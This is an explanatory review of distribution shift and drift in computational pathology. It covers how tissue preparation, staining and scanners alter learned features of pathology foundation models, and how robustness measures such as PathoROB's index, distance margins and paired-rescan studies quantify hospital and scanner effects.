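# Distribution shift and drift monitoring of learned features across hospitals, scanners and years in computational pathology

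## What is a learned feature, and what does it mean for one to drift?

Computational pathology applies machine learning to digital images of tissue. Pathologists diagnose cancer and many other diseases by examining thin, stained slices of tissue on glass slides under a microscope. A scanner can turn these slides into whole-slide images, and software can then outline a tumour, grade it or estimate the patient's prognosis. Most recent systems use learned features rather than measurements that a person defined, such as the diameter of a nucleus. A learned feature is a direction in a neural network's internal numbers that the network acquired in training. It may correspond to a gland shape, a cell type, the shade of a dye, or something that has no name.

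Distribution shift is any difference between the images developers used to build a model and the images it now receives. Drift, in the narrow sense, is distribution shift that arises over time at a place that uses the model. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), which reports the consensus of an expert group at the UK medicines regulator, also applies the word to differences between places. A feature in a finished model has fixed weights, so strictly speaking the feature does not drift, but how often it is active, how strongly, and on what tissue can change.

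### From the biopsy to the prediction

*Decoding (digital) histopathology* (Dammak, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps that turn a specimen, such as a needle biopsy of the prostate, into an image, and laboratories can differ in nearly all of them.

Tissue starts to degenerate as soon as it loses its blood supply, so a technician puts it in formalin, a formaldehyde solution that holds the cells in shape by linking proteins together. Too short a time in formalin distorts the cells. Biopsies go into formalin at once, but larger surgical specimens often wait. *Pitfalls in assessing stromal tumor infiltrating lymphocytes (sTILs) in breast cancer* attributes damaged connective tissue in one set of older excisions to variable delays and fixation times. Some tissue is frozen instead, and *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026)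 names frozen sections and formalin fixation with paraffin embedding as the two predominant methods.

Alcohol and xylene then remove the water, paraffin wax replaces it, and the technician sets the core in a wax block. The core's orientation in the block determines the plane of the image, so a badly placed structure may never appear in it.

A microtome cuts tissue into sections that are usually 2 to 5 micrometres (µm) thick. In *Impact of Tissue Thickness on Computational Quantification of Features*, Shah, Polónia and colleagues (2025) cut normal thyroid tissue from 16 patients at eight thicknesses, with the same technician, microtome, staining batch and scanner throughout. Thicker sections were darker, and the measured area of the nuclei increased with thickness up to 4 µm. Even within the usual range, nuclei in 2 µm and 5 µm sections differed significantly in brightness from those in 3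 µm sections.

Unstained tissue is almost transparent. The routine stain, H&E, combines haematoxylin, which colours nuclei blue-purple, with eosin, which colours the rest of the cell and the surrounding proteins pink. Reagents degrade with storage and temperature, pathologists prefer different balances of the two dyes, and, according to the *Virtual Evaluation of Hematoxylin & Eosin via Digital Pathology Survey (VEED) Project*, no universally accepted objective standard exists. Staining also varies within a single laboratory. Dunn, Brettle and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative assessment of H&E staining for pathology*, ran a stain-absorbing film through three staining machines of the same model on identical protocols. The standard deviation of stain uptake was 6% to 9% of the mean within a machine at one time, and 23% to 30% over five working days. The film took up dye less evenly than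 liver tissue did in the same study, so real slides probably vary less.

The technician seals the section under a coverslip, sometimes trapping an air bubble, and the slide goes to the scanner. Two scanners at 40× magnification can record different amounts of tissue per pixel, such as 0.5 µm and 0.25 µm, and lens quality separately limits sharpness. Scanning can also leave seams where the scanner photographs the slide in squares, or bands where it sweeps the slide in lines. The file, often in a manufacturer's own format, is then compressed because the image of a large slide can exceed 100,000 by 100,000 pixels.

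Such an image is too big for most hardware to process whole, so software discards the empty glass and cuts the rest into tiles. Here the developers make choices of their own. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology*, use tiles 224 µm wide. Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, use tiles of about 128 µm, with roughly a third of the area. (Gleason grading is the standard scheme for prostate cancer, and rests on the architecture of the glands.)

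Each tile now passes through a pathology foundation model, a large image encoder trained without labels on very many slides. The review *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) explains that developers can train a network without labels by giving it an artificial task whose answer lies in the images themselves. In one common family of methods, a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" network. Many pathology encoders use this kind of training, according to *MOSAIC* (2026), while others learn from pairs of images and text. The encoder turns each tile into an embedding, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,536 numbers. The training task does not separate signs of disease from the effects of staining, so an embedding can carry both, and Schoenpflug and colleagues note that current embeddings do retain information about the institution.

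One more step leads from tiles to a patient. *Domain-Specific Foundation Model Improves AI-Based Analysis of Neuropathology* (2025) describes the standard arrangement: a slide becomes a table with one row per tile and one column per embedding entry, and a small network condenses the table into a single row. In its usual form, attention-based aggregation, that network gives each tile i a weight a_i, with the weights adding up to 1, and computes

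slide embedding = a_1 z_1 + a_2 z_2 + … + a_n z_n,

where z_i is the embedding of tile i. A simple classifier turns the sum into a prediction. Since the weights themselves depend on the embeddings, a change of stain or scanner can reach the prediction by two paths: it alters the numbers in each row, and it alters which rows count. Developers commonly leave the foundation model frozen and train only these last parts, so a hospital that adopts such a system inherits the encoder's sensitivities as they are.

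### Taking an embedding apart

The individual entries of an embedding seldom mean anything on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites the embedding as a few active entries from a much larger dictionary. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, give the standard equations. For an embedding z,

h = ReLU(W_e(z − b_d) + b_e)

reconstruction = W_d h + b_d

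The encoder subtracts a fixed offset b_d from its input, multiplies by the matrix W_e, and adds a second offset b_e. ReLU then replaces every negative result with zero. The resulting vector h contains one non-negative number per dictionary entry, which is the activation of that learned feature. The decoder multiplies h by W_d, which sums the directions of the active features in proportion to their activations, and then adds b_d back.

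Training jointly minimises the squared error between z and its reconstruction, and a penalty proportional to the sum of all activations in h. Every unit of activation adds the same amount to the penalty, so an entry stays above zero only where it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty, and most entries end at zero on most tiles. The developer chooses the size of the dictionary. Witte and colleagues expand 768 numbers to 3,840, *SCALE* (2026) expands 1,536 to 12,288, and Zafeiriou and colleagues expand 1,536 to 2,048, of which 48 are active on average.

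A learned feature is not guaranteed to match a human concept. *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025) acknowledges this but reports that many do. Researchers name features after training or assign names through extra training. Zafeiriou and colleagues tied 69 of their 2,048 features to gland forms that pathologists had outlined, such as cribriform glands, in which the tumour cells form a sheet with sieve-like holes. Two autoencoders with different random starting points can learn different features from the same data, so "Feature 412" refers to a particular feature only within one trained network. Comparing its frequency in two hospitals makes sense only if both use the same encoder, autoencoder and tile size.

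The equation for h also shows how a feature can become more frequent with no change in the tissue. Let w_j be the row of W_e that belongs to feature j, and suppose that a new scanner adds the same vector δ to every embedding. The value of the feature before ReLU then moves by w_j · δ on every tile. If w_j is at right angles to δ, nothing happens. If the two point in similar directions, the feature switches on in tiles that used to fall just short. (A real scanner need not displace all embeddings equally. It may push benign glands one way and tumour another, in which case the feature changes its selectivity as well as its frequency.)

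### Three numbers that need not agree

Write h_ij for the activation of feature j on tile i, and choose a threshold τ_j that stays the same for every cohort. In a cohort of N tiles, the tile-level prevalence of the feature is

p_j = (number of tiles with h_ij > τ_j) / N.

In a cohort of S slides, the slide-level prevalence is

P_j = (number of slides with at least m tiles on which h_ij > τ_j) / S.

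During training, Zafeiriou and colleagues keep the largest activations in each batch, an average of 48 per position, and set the rest to zero. On new slides, they instead use a threshold fixed in advance. If they applied the training rule there, the total number of active features could never change, and a feature could become rarer merely because others had grown stronger.

The choice of m needs as much care. Suppose that m is 1 and that each tile independently has a 1% chance of activating a feature. A biopsy with 100 tiles then has a 63% chance of counting as positive, and a surgical specimen with 1,000 tiles is almost certain to count as positive. In practice, neighbouring tiles resemble each other, so the chance would rise more slowly with the number of tiles. If a department started to scan more surgical specimens, P_j would rise even if p_j did not change. Requiring a fixed share of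 each slide's tiles to be active, rather than a fixed number, removes most of this effect. Tile size affects p_j in a similar way, because a larger tile is more likely to contain at least one cribriform gland.

Mean activation is the average of h_ij over all tiles, including those where the feature is inactive. Activation share is the sum of the activations of a chosen set of features on a tile, divided by the sum of all activations on that tile. Zafeiriou and colleagues compute it for their 69 named features, using positions 32 µm wide instead of whole tiles.

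An invented cohort of four tiles shows how the three measures can differ. The threshold is 1, the chosen set contains only one feature, "cribriform", and the last column averages that feature's activation share over the four tiles.

| Situation | Cribriform feature, tiles 1–4 | All other features, tiles 1–4 | Prevalence | Mean activation | Mean activation share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 8, 8, 6, 6 | 50% | 1.0 | 12.5% |
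| Everything on tiles 3 and 4 doubles | 0, 0, 4, 4 | 8, 8, 12, 12 | 50% | 2.0 | 12.5% |
| Tile 3 fades, tile 4 strengthens | 0, 0, 0.5, 3.5 | 8, 8, 1.5, 10.5 | 25% | 1.0 | 12.5% |
| Other features grow on tiles 3 and 4 | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 8, 8, 14, 14 | 50% | 1.0 | 6.25% |

Exactly one measure changes in each altered row. A hospital that tracked only prevalence would notice the fading tile and miss the other two changes. The bottom row is perhaps the most awkward for anyone interpreting a model, because the cribriform feature behaves exactly as before but makes up half as much of the input to the next step.

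### Kinds of shift

Statisticians classify shifts by which part of the relation between images and diagnoses has changed. Let x be the image, or its embedding, and y the diagnosis. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) strictly defines each shift as a change in one part while another stays fixed.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of images, p(x), changes while p(y | x), the probability of each diagnosis given the image, does not. The usual example is a laboratory that replaces its scanner but still sees the same patients. Under label shift, the distribution of diagnoses, p(y), changes while p(x | y) does not, as when a hospital becomes a referral centre for prostate cancer and receives more high-grade tumours that look the same as before. Under concept shift (Dolin and colleagues call it concept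 drift), p(y | x) changes while p(x) does not. This would happen if revised grading rules moved some gland form from Gleason pattern 3 to pattern 4, which would change the correct answers for identical slides.

Rotalinti and colleagues use looser definitions, which require only that a given part has changed, not that the rest has stayed the same. These are better suited to hospitals, where several things tend to change at once.

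Laboratories tend to classify shifts by their source. Technical shift comes from preparation, staining, scanning or file handling, and case-mix shift comes from changes in the patients and diseases that arrive. Technical shift is usually classed as covariate shift, although it can also change p(y | x). If a new scanner renders benign nuclei as dark as the old one rendered malignant nuclei, the same x no longer implies the same y. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that one can seldom verify that p(y | x) is constant without testing for it. Case-mix shift is label shift when the proportions of the diagnoses change, and covariate shift when, say, more samples show inflammation but a given appearance still implies the same diagnosis. Pure concept shift is neither technical nor case-mix, since it comes from people changing the diagnostic criteria. It leaves the prevalence of every feature unchanged,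 so a monitor that uses only images cannot detect it.

How often a feature is active matters to a pathologist who wants to know why the model called a slide cancer, because the feature's value as evidence depends on where else it is active. For example, if 10% of all tiles are tumour and the cribriform feature is active on 30% of tumour tiles and 2% of benign tiles, it is active on 4.8% of tiles overall (its prevalence), and 62.5% of those active tiles are tumour. If the share of tumour tiles doubles, which is a case-mix shift, prevalence rises to 7.6% and 79% of the active tiles are tumour. If instead the patients stay the same but a new scanner raises the rate on benign tiles from 2% to 5.1%, prevalence also rises to 7.6%, but the pathologist still sees the label "cribriform glands" when only about 40% of the active tiles are tumour.

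## How much of the hospital is in a pathology model's features?

The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is a public archive of over 20,000 slide images from 24 types of tumour, with clinical and genetic data on the same patients. Hundreds of hospitals and tissue banks supplied the specimens, and many researchers have both trained and tested models on its slides. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) showed that a network can identify which hospital submitted a slide, and that this can inflate the measured accuracy of models built for other purposes.

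### Recognising the hospital

For each of six cancers, Howard and colleagues trained a network to predict which hospital had submitted a slide, using tiles about 300 µm wide from tumour that a pathologist had outlined. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the network ranks a random slide from a given hospital above a random slide from elsewhere (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The average AUROC ranged from 0.964 for squamous lung cancer to 0.998 for clear cell kidney cancer.

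Hospitals also treat different patients. In the breast cancer slides, age, ancestry, hormone receptor status and several other characteristics varied significantly between hospitals. But a network given only such clinical data, without images, averaged 0.623 at identifying the hospital. The images therefore contain far more information about the hospital than these records do, although an image can also show differences between patients that the records leave out.

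The usual remedy at the time was stain normalisation, in which software adjusts the colours of each image to match a reference. Howard and colleagues tried several methods, including conversion to greyscale, and the average AUROC for identifying the hospital stayed above 0.850 with all of them. Normalisation reduced some colour differences between hospitals, such as in the average amount of red, but it hardly changed the texture statistics, which describe how often lighter and darker pixels lie next to each other. In breast cancer, every texture statistic still differed more between hospitals than any colour statistic did. Forcing the textures to match would be risky, since texture also reflects tumour biology.

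To compare the effects of staining and patient differences, Howard and colleagues built an artificial "hospital" from slides that all came from the University of Pittsburgh. A network had to pick out 23 target slides from 69. The researchers made the targets biologically different by choosing more tumours without oestrogen receptors, or technically different by raising hue, saturation and brightness by up to 5%. With the colour change on all 23 targets, the AUROC was 1.00, and the most effective normalisation lowered it only to 0.934. Once many targets had the colour change, adding the biological difference no longer consistently improved recognition. They conclude that technical differences are the main reason networks recognise hospitals so well. The experiment supports this, but it tested only one biological trait and one artificial colour change, and real hospitals differ in many more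 ways.

### Keeping each hospital on one side of the test

Recognising the hospital is a problem only because hospitals also differ in what researchers want to predict. Suppose 80% of one hospital's patients have a certain mutation, compared with 20% elsewhere. A model can then score well by recognising that hospital's slides and predicting the mutation, without having found any sign of it in the tissue.

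Ordinary cross-validation does not reveal this. It divides the slides into, say, three parts, trains on two, tests on the third, and repeats until each part has been used for testing. Each hospital's slides end up in all three parts, so the model is always tested on hospitals that were also in its training data. Preserved-site cross-validation puts all of a hospital's slides in the same part, so the model is tested only on hospitals it was not trained on.

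The difficulty is that hospitals come in fixed lumps, and a careless division could leave one part with nearly all the mutated tumours. Howard and colleagues therefore choose the division by optimisation. Let m_sc be 1 if hospital s goes into part c and 0 otherwise, let n_sf be the number of its patients in category f (such as "mutated"), and let K be the number of parts. They minimise

error = Σ_f Σ_c ( Σ_s m_sc n_sf − Σ_s n_sf / K )²

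with the condition that each hospital goes into exactly one part. If 60 patients in the archive have the mutation and there are three parts, each should receive 20, and a part with 23 adds (23 − 20)² = 9 to the error. This gave a perfect balance for 32 of 58 prediction tasks. The seven tasks with serious imbalances were all in colorectal cancer, where fewer hospitals had contributed.

Across the 58 tasks, AUROC fell by 0.069 on average when Howard and colleagues trained and tested the models on slides from different hospitals. Of the 56 characteristics that models could predict under ordinary cross-validation, 20 were no longer detectable. AUROC for predicting genetic ancestry from breast cancer slides fell from 0.798 to 0.507, which is about chance level, and AUROC for predicting RHOA mutations in head and neck cancer fell from 0.733 to 0.470. The drop was much smaller for characteristics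 that pathologists can see themselves. AUROC hardly changed for tumour grade in kidney cancer or for distinguishing ductal from lobular breast cancer.

Preserved-site cross-validation can err in the other direction. If a real link between tissue and mutation exists at only one hospital, the method hides it. Some of the mutations were also rare enough for chance to account for part of the change. But ancestry offers a more direct check. The University of Chicago was the only contributor of breast cancer slides whose patients were mostly of African ancestry, and models from ordinary cross-validation wrongly assigned African ancestry to tiles from its European patients more often than models that had never seen the hospital. (There were only three such patients.)

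### Twenty foundation models

Howard and colleagues trained their networks on slides from TCGA. Pathology foundation models learn from far more slides, but their features still appear to carry information about the hospital. In *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) tested 20 of these models with PathoROB, a public benchmark, and found weaknesses in all 20. The benchmark contains about 100,000 tiles from 34 medical centres, in 28 biological classes such as tumour, normal tissue or type of cancer. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, a simple classifier can identify the centre from the models' embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy.

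That figure shows that information about the hospital is present, but not how much it matters. A linear classifier can separate two hospitals using a single direction in the embedding, whereas the distance between two embeddings depends on all directions. Several uses of these models rely on distance. In case retrieval, a pathologist searches an archive for similar-looking cases, and if the hospital dominates the distances, the results will tend to come from the same hospital whether or not they show the same disease. Clustering, which groups slides by similarity, has the same weakness. On lymph node slides from two Dutch hospitals, embeddings from the model Phikon-v2 separate first by hospital, while those from Virchow2 separate first into tumour and normal tissue, and then by hospital.

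BIFOLD describes a model that confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because the tile came from a hospital that had supplied mostly normal tissue in training. Kömen and colleagues test for this by fitting simple classifiers to frozen embeddings while gradually tying the diagnosis to the hospital in the training data. The training sets range from one where tumour and normal tiles come equally from both hospitals to one where all the tumour comes from one hospital and all the normal tissue from the other. The total numbers of tiles stay the same, and so does the test set, in which hospital and diagnosis are unrelated. Any loss of accuracy therefore comes from the classifier using the hospital as a shortcut.

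### The robustness index

PathoROB's main measure, the robustness index, asks whether neighbouring embeddings have the same biology or the same hospital in common. Take one tile, the anchor, and find the k tiles whose embeddings are closest to it, leaving out tiles from the same slide. Each neighbour falls into one of four groups:

- SS: same biological class, same hospital
- SO: same class, other hospital
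- OS: other class, same hospital
- OO: other class, other hospital

An SS neighbour could be close for either reason, and an OO neighbour for neither, so the index ignores both groups. An SO neighbour is close in spite of coming from another hospital, which is evidence that biology organises the embedding. An OS neighbour is close in spite of showing different tissue, which is evidence for the hospital. The index adds up both counts over all anchors and takes

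robustness index = SO / (SO + OS).

Suppose the anchor is a tumour tile from hospital A. Its ten nearest neighbours are four tumour tiles from A (SS), three tumour tiles from B (SO), two normal tiles from A (OS) and one normal tile from B (OO). The index for this neighbourhood is 3 / (3 + 2) = 0.6. A value of 1 means that every informative neighbour shares the anchor's biology but not its hospital, and a value of 0 means that every one shares its hospital but not its biology.

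de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, had earlier given the same name to a different quantity. They divided the number of neighbours of the same class by the number from the same hospital, which is (SS + SO) / (SS + OS). The ten neighbours above give 7/6, or about 1.17, instead of 0.6. Both versions place the balance point where SO equals OS, at 1 in the old version and 0.5 in the new, but otherwise one cannot convert between them without knowing SS. With 94 SS neighbours, three SO, two OS and one OO, the new index would still be 0.6, and the old one would drop to 97/96, or about 1.01. So the 1.2 that de Jong and colleagues report for Virchow2 and the 0.74 for Phikon-v2 do not belong in a table with PathoROB scores. The confusion has continued in print: *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center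 dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) uses the old ratio, with 25 neighbours where de Jong and colleagues use 50.

Even two values of the new index may not be comparable if they come from different datasets, because the value that random embeddings would give depends on the number of classes and hospitals. For a dataset with two classes, two hospitals and equal numbers in each combination, it would be 0.5. PathoROB's oesophagus dataset has six classes and three hospitals, so each anchor has two combinations that count as SO and five that count as OS, and random embeddings would give about 2/7, or 0.29.

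### Why the errors are systematic

OS neighbours, which come from the same centre as a tile but belong to a different class, can cause a model to misclassify it. De Jong and colleagues studied this with a classifier that gives each tile the most common class among its nearest neighbours. Whenever it named the wrong cancer, they checked which centres the neighbours of that wrong class came from. They limited this analysis to breast and colon cancer, for which they had tiles from five centres each. If the centre had no effect on the embeddings, about a fifth of these misleading neighbours would come from the tile's own centre. The share was higher for all ten models they tested, and for Phikon-v2 it was over 95% among the closest neighbours. They call misleading neighbours from the tile's own centre same-center confounders.

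Same-center confounders cause systematic errors by pulling a hospital's slides towards whichever diagnoses its reference slides contain. Examining more tissue from the same patient would help cancel random errors but not these, because a second slide has usually been through the same laboratory and scanner and is likely to be wrong in the same way. Overall accuracy can hide the problem because most of the errors may come from one hospital.

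### One score for a model, or one for each tile

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, object to how neighbours are selected for the index. PathoROB chooses k so that neighbours predict the biological class as well as possible. SS tiles help most with that prediction, but the index excludes them. On PathoROB's lymph node dataset, Camelyon, this procedure gives k = 11, but the nearest SO or OS tile is typically at about rank 149. Depending on the model, only 10% to 46% of the tiles have any informative neighbour and contribute to the score, so different models are in effect scored on different tiles.

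Their alternative searches outwards from each tile until it has found five SO and five OS neighbours, however far away they are. If d_SO and d_OS are the mean distances to the two sets, the margin for that tile is

(d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO).

With d_SO = 0.20 and d_OS = 0.30, the margin is 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20. A positive margin means that matching tissue from another hospital is closer than different tissue from the same hospital. Multiplying all distances by a constant changes nothing, so models with widely spread embeddings gain no advantage. Grisi and colleagues computed both measures on Camelyon for 20 pathology encoders and for DINOv2-B, an encoder trained on ordinary photographs. These are some of their results:

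| Encoder | Accuracy, tumour or normal | Accuracy, hospital | Robustness index | Tiles that count towards the index | Median margin | Tiles with margin of zero or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.988 | 0.957 | 0.806 | 31% | 0.20 | 13% |
| CONCH | 0.971 | 0.954 | 0.662 | 36% | 0.20 | 23% |
| UNI2-h | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.515 | 13% | 0.04 | 37% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.954 | 0.999 | 0.019 | 17% | −0.21 | 93% |
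| Hibou-L | 0.971 | 1.000 | 0.013 | 12% | −0.44 | 99% |
| DINOv2-B | 0.919 | 0.912 | 0.561 | 68% | 0.05 | 35% |

A model's accuracy at recognising tumour barely predicts its robustness. Hibou-L and CONCH recognise tumour equally well but are at opposite ends of the table. Training on pathology slides does not guarantee a weaker site signature either, since the photograph encoder has a higher index than UNI2-h, although it is worse at recognising tumour.

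Grisi and colleagues criticise PathoROB, but their own measure ranks models in nearly the same order (the rank correlation on Camelyon is 0.95). They acknowledge that both rankings are also much the same as ranking models by how accurately a tile's neighbours reveal its hospital. Their contribution is the tile-level result in the last column. Even for Virchow2, the hospital matters at least as much as the tissue in about one tile in eight, and a pooled score cannot show which tiles those are. If most of them came from one rare tumour type, a good average could hide the problem.

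Scores also depend heavily on the dataset. Phikon-v2 has an index of 0.019 on Camelyon and 0.741 on the oesophagus slides, so a model's index means little without the name of the dataset.

Both measures predict the shortcut errors in PathoROB's classifier test. Across the three datasets, the rank correlation with resistance to the shortcut is 0.88 to 0.93 for the median margin and 0.86 to 0.92 for the index. Grisi and colleagues also changed how that test measures lost accuracy. PathoROB divides the loss by the original accuracy, so a fall from 0.60 to 0.50 and a fall from 0.95 to 0.792 both count as about 17%. Grisi and colleagues divide it by the original accuracy above chance instead. With two classes, chance is 0.50, so the first classifier has lost all of its accuracy above chance and the second about a third.

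They extended the comparison to four encoders that produce one embedding per slide, using 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centres. Only PRISM had a positive median margin for distinguishing cancer from benign tissue. On a larger set with six grade groups, all four medians were negative. Finer distinctions are plausibly more vulnerable, since neighbouring grades look more alike than cancer and benign tissue do, but these results do not prove it because the two sets differ in more than their labels.

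### Simulated damage and the question of size

Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, measure robustness to altered images rather than to a change of hospital. They fit a linear classifier to the embeddings of each of twelve pathology foundation models, then alter the test images in eleven ways, including noise, blur, compression and stain changes. For each permitted strength, software searches for the alteration that harms the prediction most. Their score is the AUROC averaged over all strengths. Noise, brightness and compression did the most harm, with scores of about 0.4 to 0.6. Scores were about 0.6 to 0.75 for stain and colour changes, and 0.8 or more for blur, rotation, cropping and zoom.

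Phikon-v2 is among the best models by this measure and close to the worst by the others. These results are compatible because a linear classifier can ignore the directions that reveal the hospital, provided that hospital and diagnosis are unrelated in its training data, whereas the index and the margin depend on every direction. Simulated blur or colour change may also resemble real differences between laboratories only loosely. The results from Yajnik and colleagues are more useful to a hospital checking whether a trained classifier will still work on a poor scan, while PathoROB is more useful for retrieving similar cases from several hospitals.

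In a separate test, Yajnik and colleagues grouped similar embeddings within each class and held out one group at a time. The mean AUROC fell by 0.02 on one dataset and by 0.23 on another. The groups may reflect the hospital, the organ or something else, so these losses cannot be used to predict performance at a new hospital.

They also dispute the value of size. In their tests, robustness stopped improving beyond roughly 300 to 600 million parameters. BIFOLD, by contrast, reports that larger models trained on more diverse data did best on PathoROB, and *HERO* (2026), which introduces a new encoder, finds that the index rises with the logarithm of the number of training slides. Much of this disagreement disappears once one separates parameters from data: Yajnik and colleagues themselves name data quality and diversity as the likelier source of further gains. But the evidence for the number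 of slides is weaker than it looks. The *HERO* trend rests on six public models, and the encoders that Grisi and colleagues tested include awkward exceptions. Hibou-L learned from more than a million slides and came last on Camelyon. Midnight-12k learned from 12,000 and had the highest median margin on the other two datasets. (All of those 12,000 came from TCGA, which supplied one of the two datasets, but it still led on the oesophagus slides after Grisi and colleagues had set aside the cases from TCGA.)

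### What a comparison of hospitals cannot separate

These measures all describe the embedding as a whole and do not show which learned features vary with the hospital. A classifier could identify the hospital with 99% accuracy from a few features for dye and sharpness, while the feature for cribriform glands behaved the same way everywhere. A high robustness index, in turn, does not rule out a hospital effect on any particular feature, including the one for cribriform glands.

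Testing the features one at a time would show which ones differ between hospitals, but not why. Suppose the cribriform feature is active on 5% of prostate tiles at hospital A and 8% at hospital B. B may see more advanced cancers, cut thicker sections, stain more darkly or use another scanner. If each hospital has its own patients, staining protocol and scanner, any division of the three-percentage-point difference among these causes fits the data equally well. More slides from the same two hospitals would make both percentages more precise but would not help separate the causes. More hospitals help only if some of them share a scanner or a protocol, and even then their patients differ.

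PathoROB takes equal numbers of tiles from each class at each hospital, which removes differences in how common the classes are. Differences within a class remain. For example, two hospitals can contribute the same number of tumour tiles while one has more high-grade tumours. Grisi and colleagues acknowledge that a hospital label combines several technical causes. The label can also reflect real differences between patients, so subtracting each hospital's average embedding would remove some of those differences along with the effects of stain and scanner. Isolating the scanner's effect requires scanning the same slides on different scanners.

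## What do a new scanner or preparation do to features of the same tissue?

In a paired rescan, a laboratory scans the same glass slide on two or more machines. Patient, tissue, section and stain are identical in both images, so a consistent difference between their features must come from the scanner or from its software and file handling. (Two scans on one machine also differ a little, and repeating a scan shows by how much.)

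Pairing tiles also reveals changes that prevalence alone does not show. Suppose a laboratory cuts 100 matching tiles from two scans, and a learned feature has a prevalence of 30% in each. The feature may be active on 20 tiles in both scans, on 10 only in the old scan and on 10 only in the new one. A third of the tiles active in each scan are then inactive in the other, so a pathologist who opens the active tiles from each scan will see partly different tissue.

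The design leaves out differences between patients and everything that happens before scanning, such as fixation, cutting and staining. It also measures the scanner's effect only on the slides tested, and a scanner that performs well on one laboratory's dark stain may do worse on another's pale stain.

### SCORPION and PLISM

Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *SCORPION*, scanned 48 H&E slides on five machines: the Leica Aperio AT2 and GT450, the Roche Ventana DP200, the 3DHistech P1000 and the Philips UFS B300. Software aligned the scans of each slide by matching distinctive points, then shifting, rotating and stretching the images. The researchers cropped ten regions, each 800 µm wide, from every slide, which gave 480 tissue samples and, with five scans of each, 2,400 images. Samples from the same slide are not independent.

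The PLISM dataset also varies the staining. Its slides are tissue microarrays, which hold small pieces from many specimens side by side. According to *Registered multi-device/staining histology image dataset for domain-agnostic machine learning models*, each slide contains 46 human tissues, and the images come from scanners and smartphones. The scanner images cover 13 staining conditions on seven scanners, or 91 combinations.

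SCORPION keeps the tissue exactly the same. PLISM uses consecutive sections for its different stains, so its only true paired rescans are those of one stained slide on different scanners. Neighbouring sections look much alike, but they contain different slices of each nucleus, and a small gland can end between them. *Reproducibility of digital pathology features* found high overall agreement between the features of benign prostate sections roughly 50 and 100 µm apart, but cautions that the remaining differences may be biological. Consecutive sections should agree better, though agreement may differ in tumours. A clean comparison of two stains would need a third section that repeats one of them, to measure how much features change between sections with the same stain.

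Some of PLISM's 13 staining conditions are also more extreme than a hospital is likely to produce. Schoenpflug and colleagues excluded two of them because the tissue had been left in haematoxylin overnight. An average over all 13 may therefore overstate the effect of ordinary staining differences.

### What colour statistics reveal

Ryu and colleagues computed the mean and standard deviation of the red, green and blue pixel values in every SCORPION image. They also extracted features with ResNet50, a network trained on ordinary photographs, and plotted them in two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep similar items close together.

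When they plotted all images without using the pairing, images from the five scanners overlapped substantially in both colour and features. When they instead measured each image's deviation from the AT2 image of the same region, the features separated easily by scanner. The colour statistics did too, except that those of the GT450 did not separate clearly from those of the AT2.

Pairing matters because differences between regions can hide a scanner's effect. Suppose the average red value varies from 120 to 220 between regions, because some contain more nuclei than others, and a new scanner adds 5 to every region. The two ranges, 120 to 220 and 125 to 225, overlap almost completely, but the difference between the new and old values is exactly 5 in every region.

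The GT450 result suggests that a laboratory monitoring scanners by average colour could miss a switch from the AT2 to the GT450, because the switch could change the learned features while barely changing the colour statistics. Other pixel measurements might still detect it, since means and standard deviations ignore sharpness and texture. A scanner change is also much harder to detect from colour in practice than in SCORPION, because a hospital that has replaced its scanner usually has new patients on the new machine and no scans of the same tissue from the old one for comparison.

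### Five scanners and 384 breast cancers

Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough paired study so far, *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*. They scanned 384 breast cancer slides, one per patient and all from a single Stockholm hospital, on each of five machines: a Grundium Ocus20, a Grundium Ocus40, a Philips Ultra Fast Scanner and two Hamamatsu NanoZoomer-XR scanners of the same model. The two Hamamatsu machines serve as a control, because a sound measure of scanner effects should show little difference between them.

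The researchers ran 13 pathology encoders on the images, plus ResNet-IN, a network trained on photographs. They rescaled every scan to 0.435 µm per pixel and cut tiles about 111 µm wide. They kept blurry tiles because a blur filter would have removed more tissue from some scanners' images than from others. (A laboratory that uses such a filter may change a feature's prevalence just by changing which tiles reach the encoder.) They represented each slide by the average of all its tile embeddings.

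One way to measure how far a slide moves between scanners is the cosine distance between its two embeddings u and v,

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 0 when they point in the same direction. By this measure ResNet-IN was the most stable of all 14 encoders, and UNI and UNI2-h were the least stable. But ResNet-IN's result is misleading. It places all slides close together, whoever the patient is, so two scans of one slide are close as well. If one encoder puts rescans 0.01 apart and different patients 0.02 apart, while another puts them 0.05 and 0.40 apart, the second has the larger distance between rescans and much the better separation of patients.

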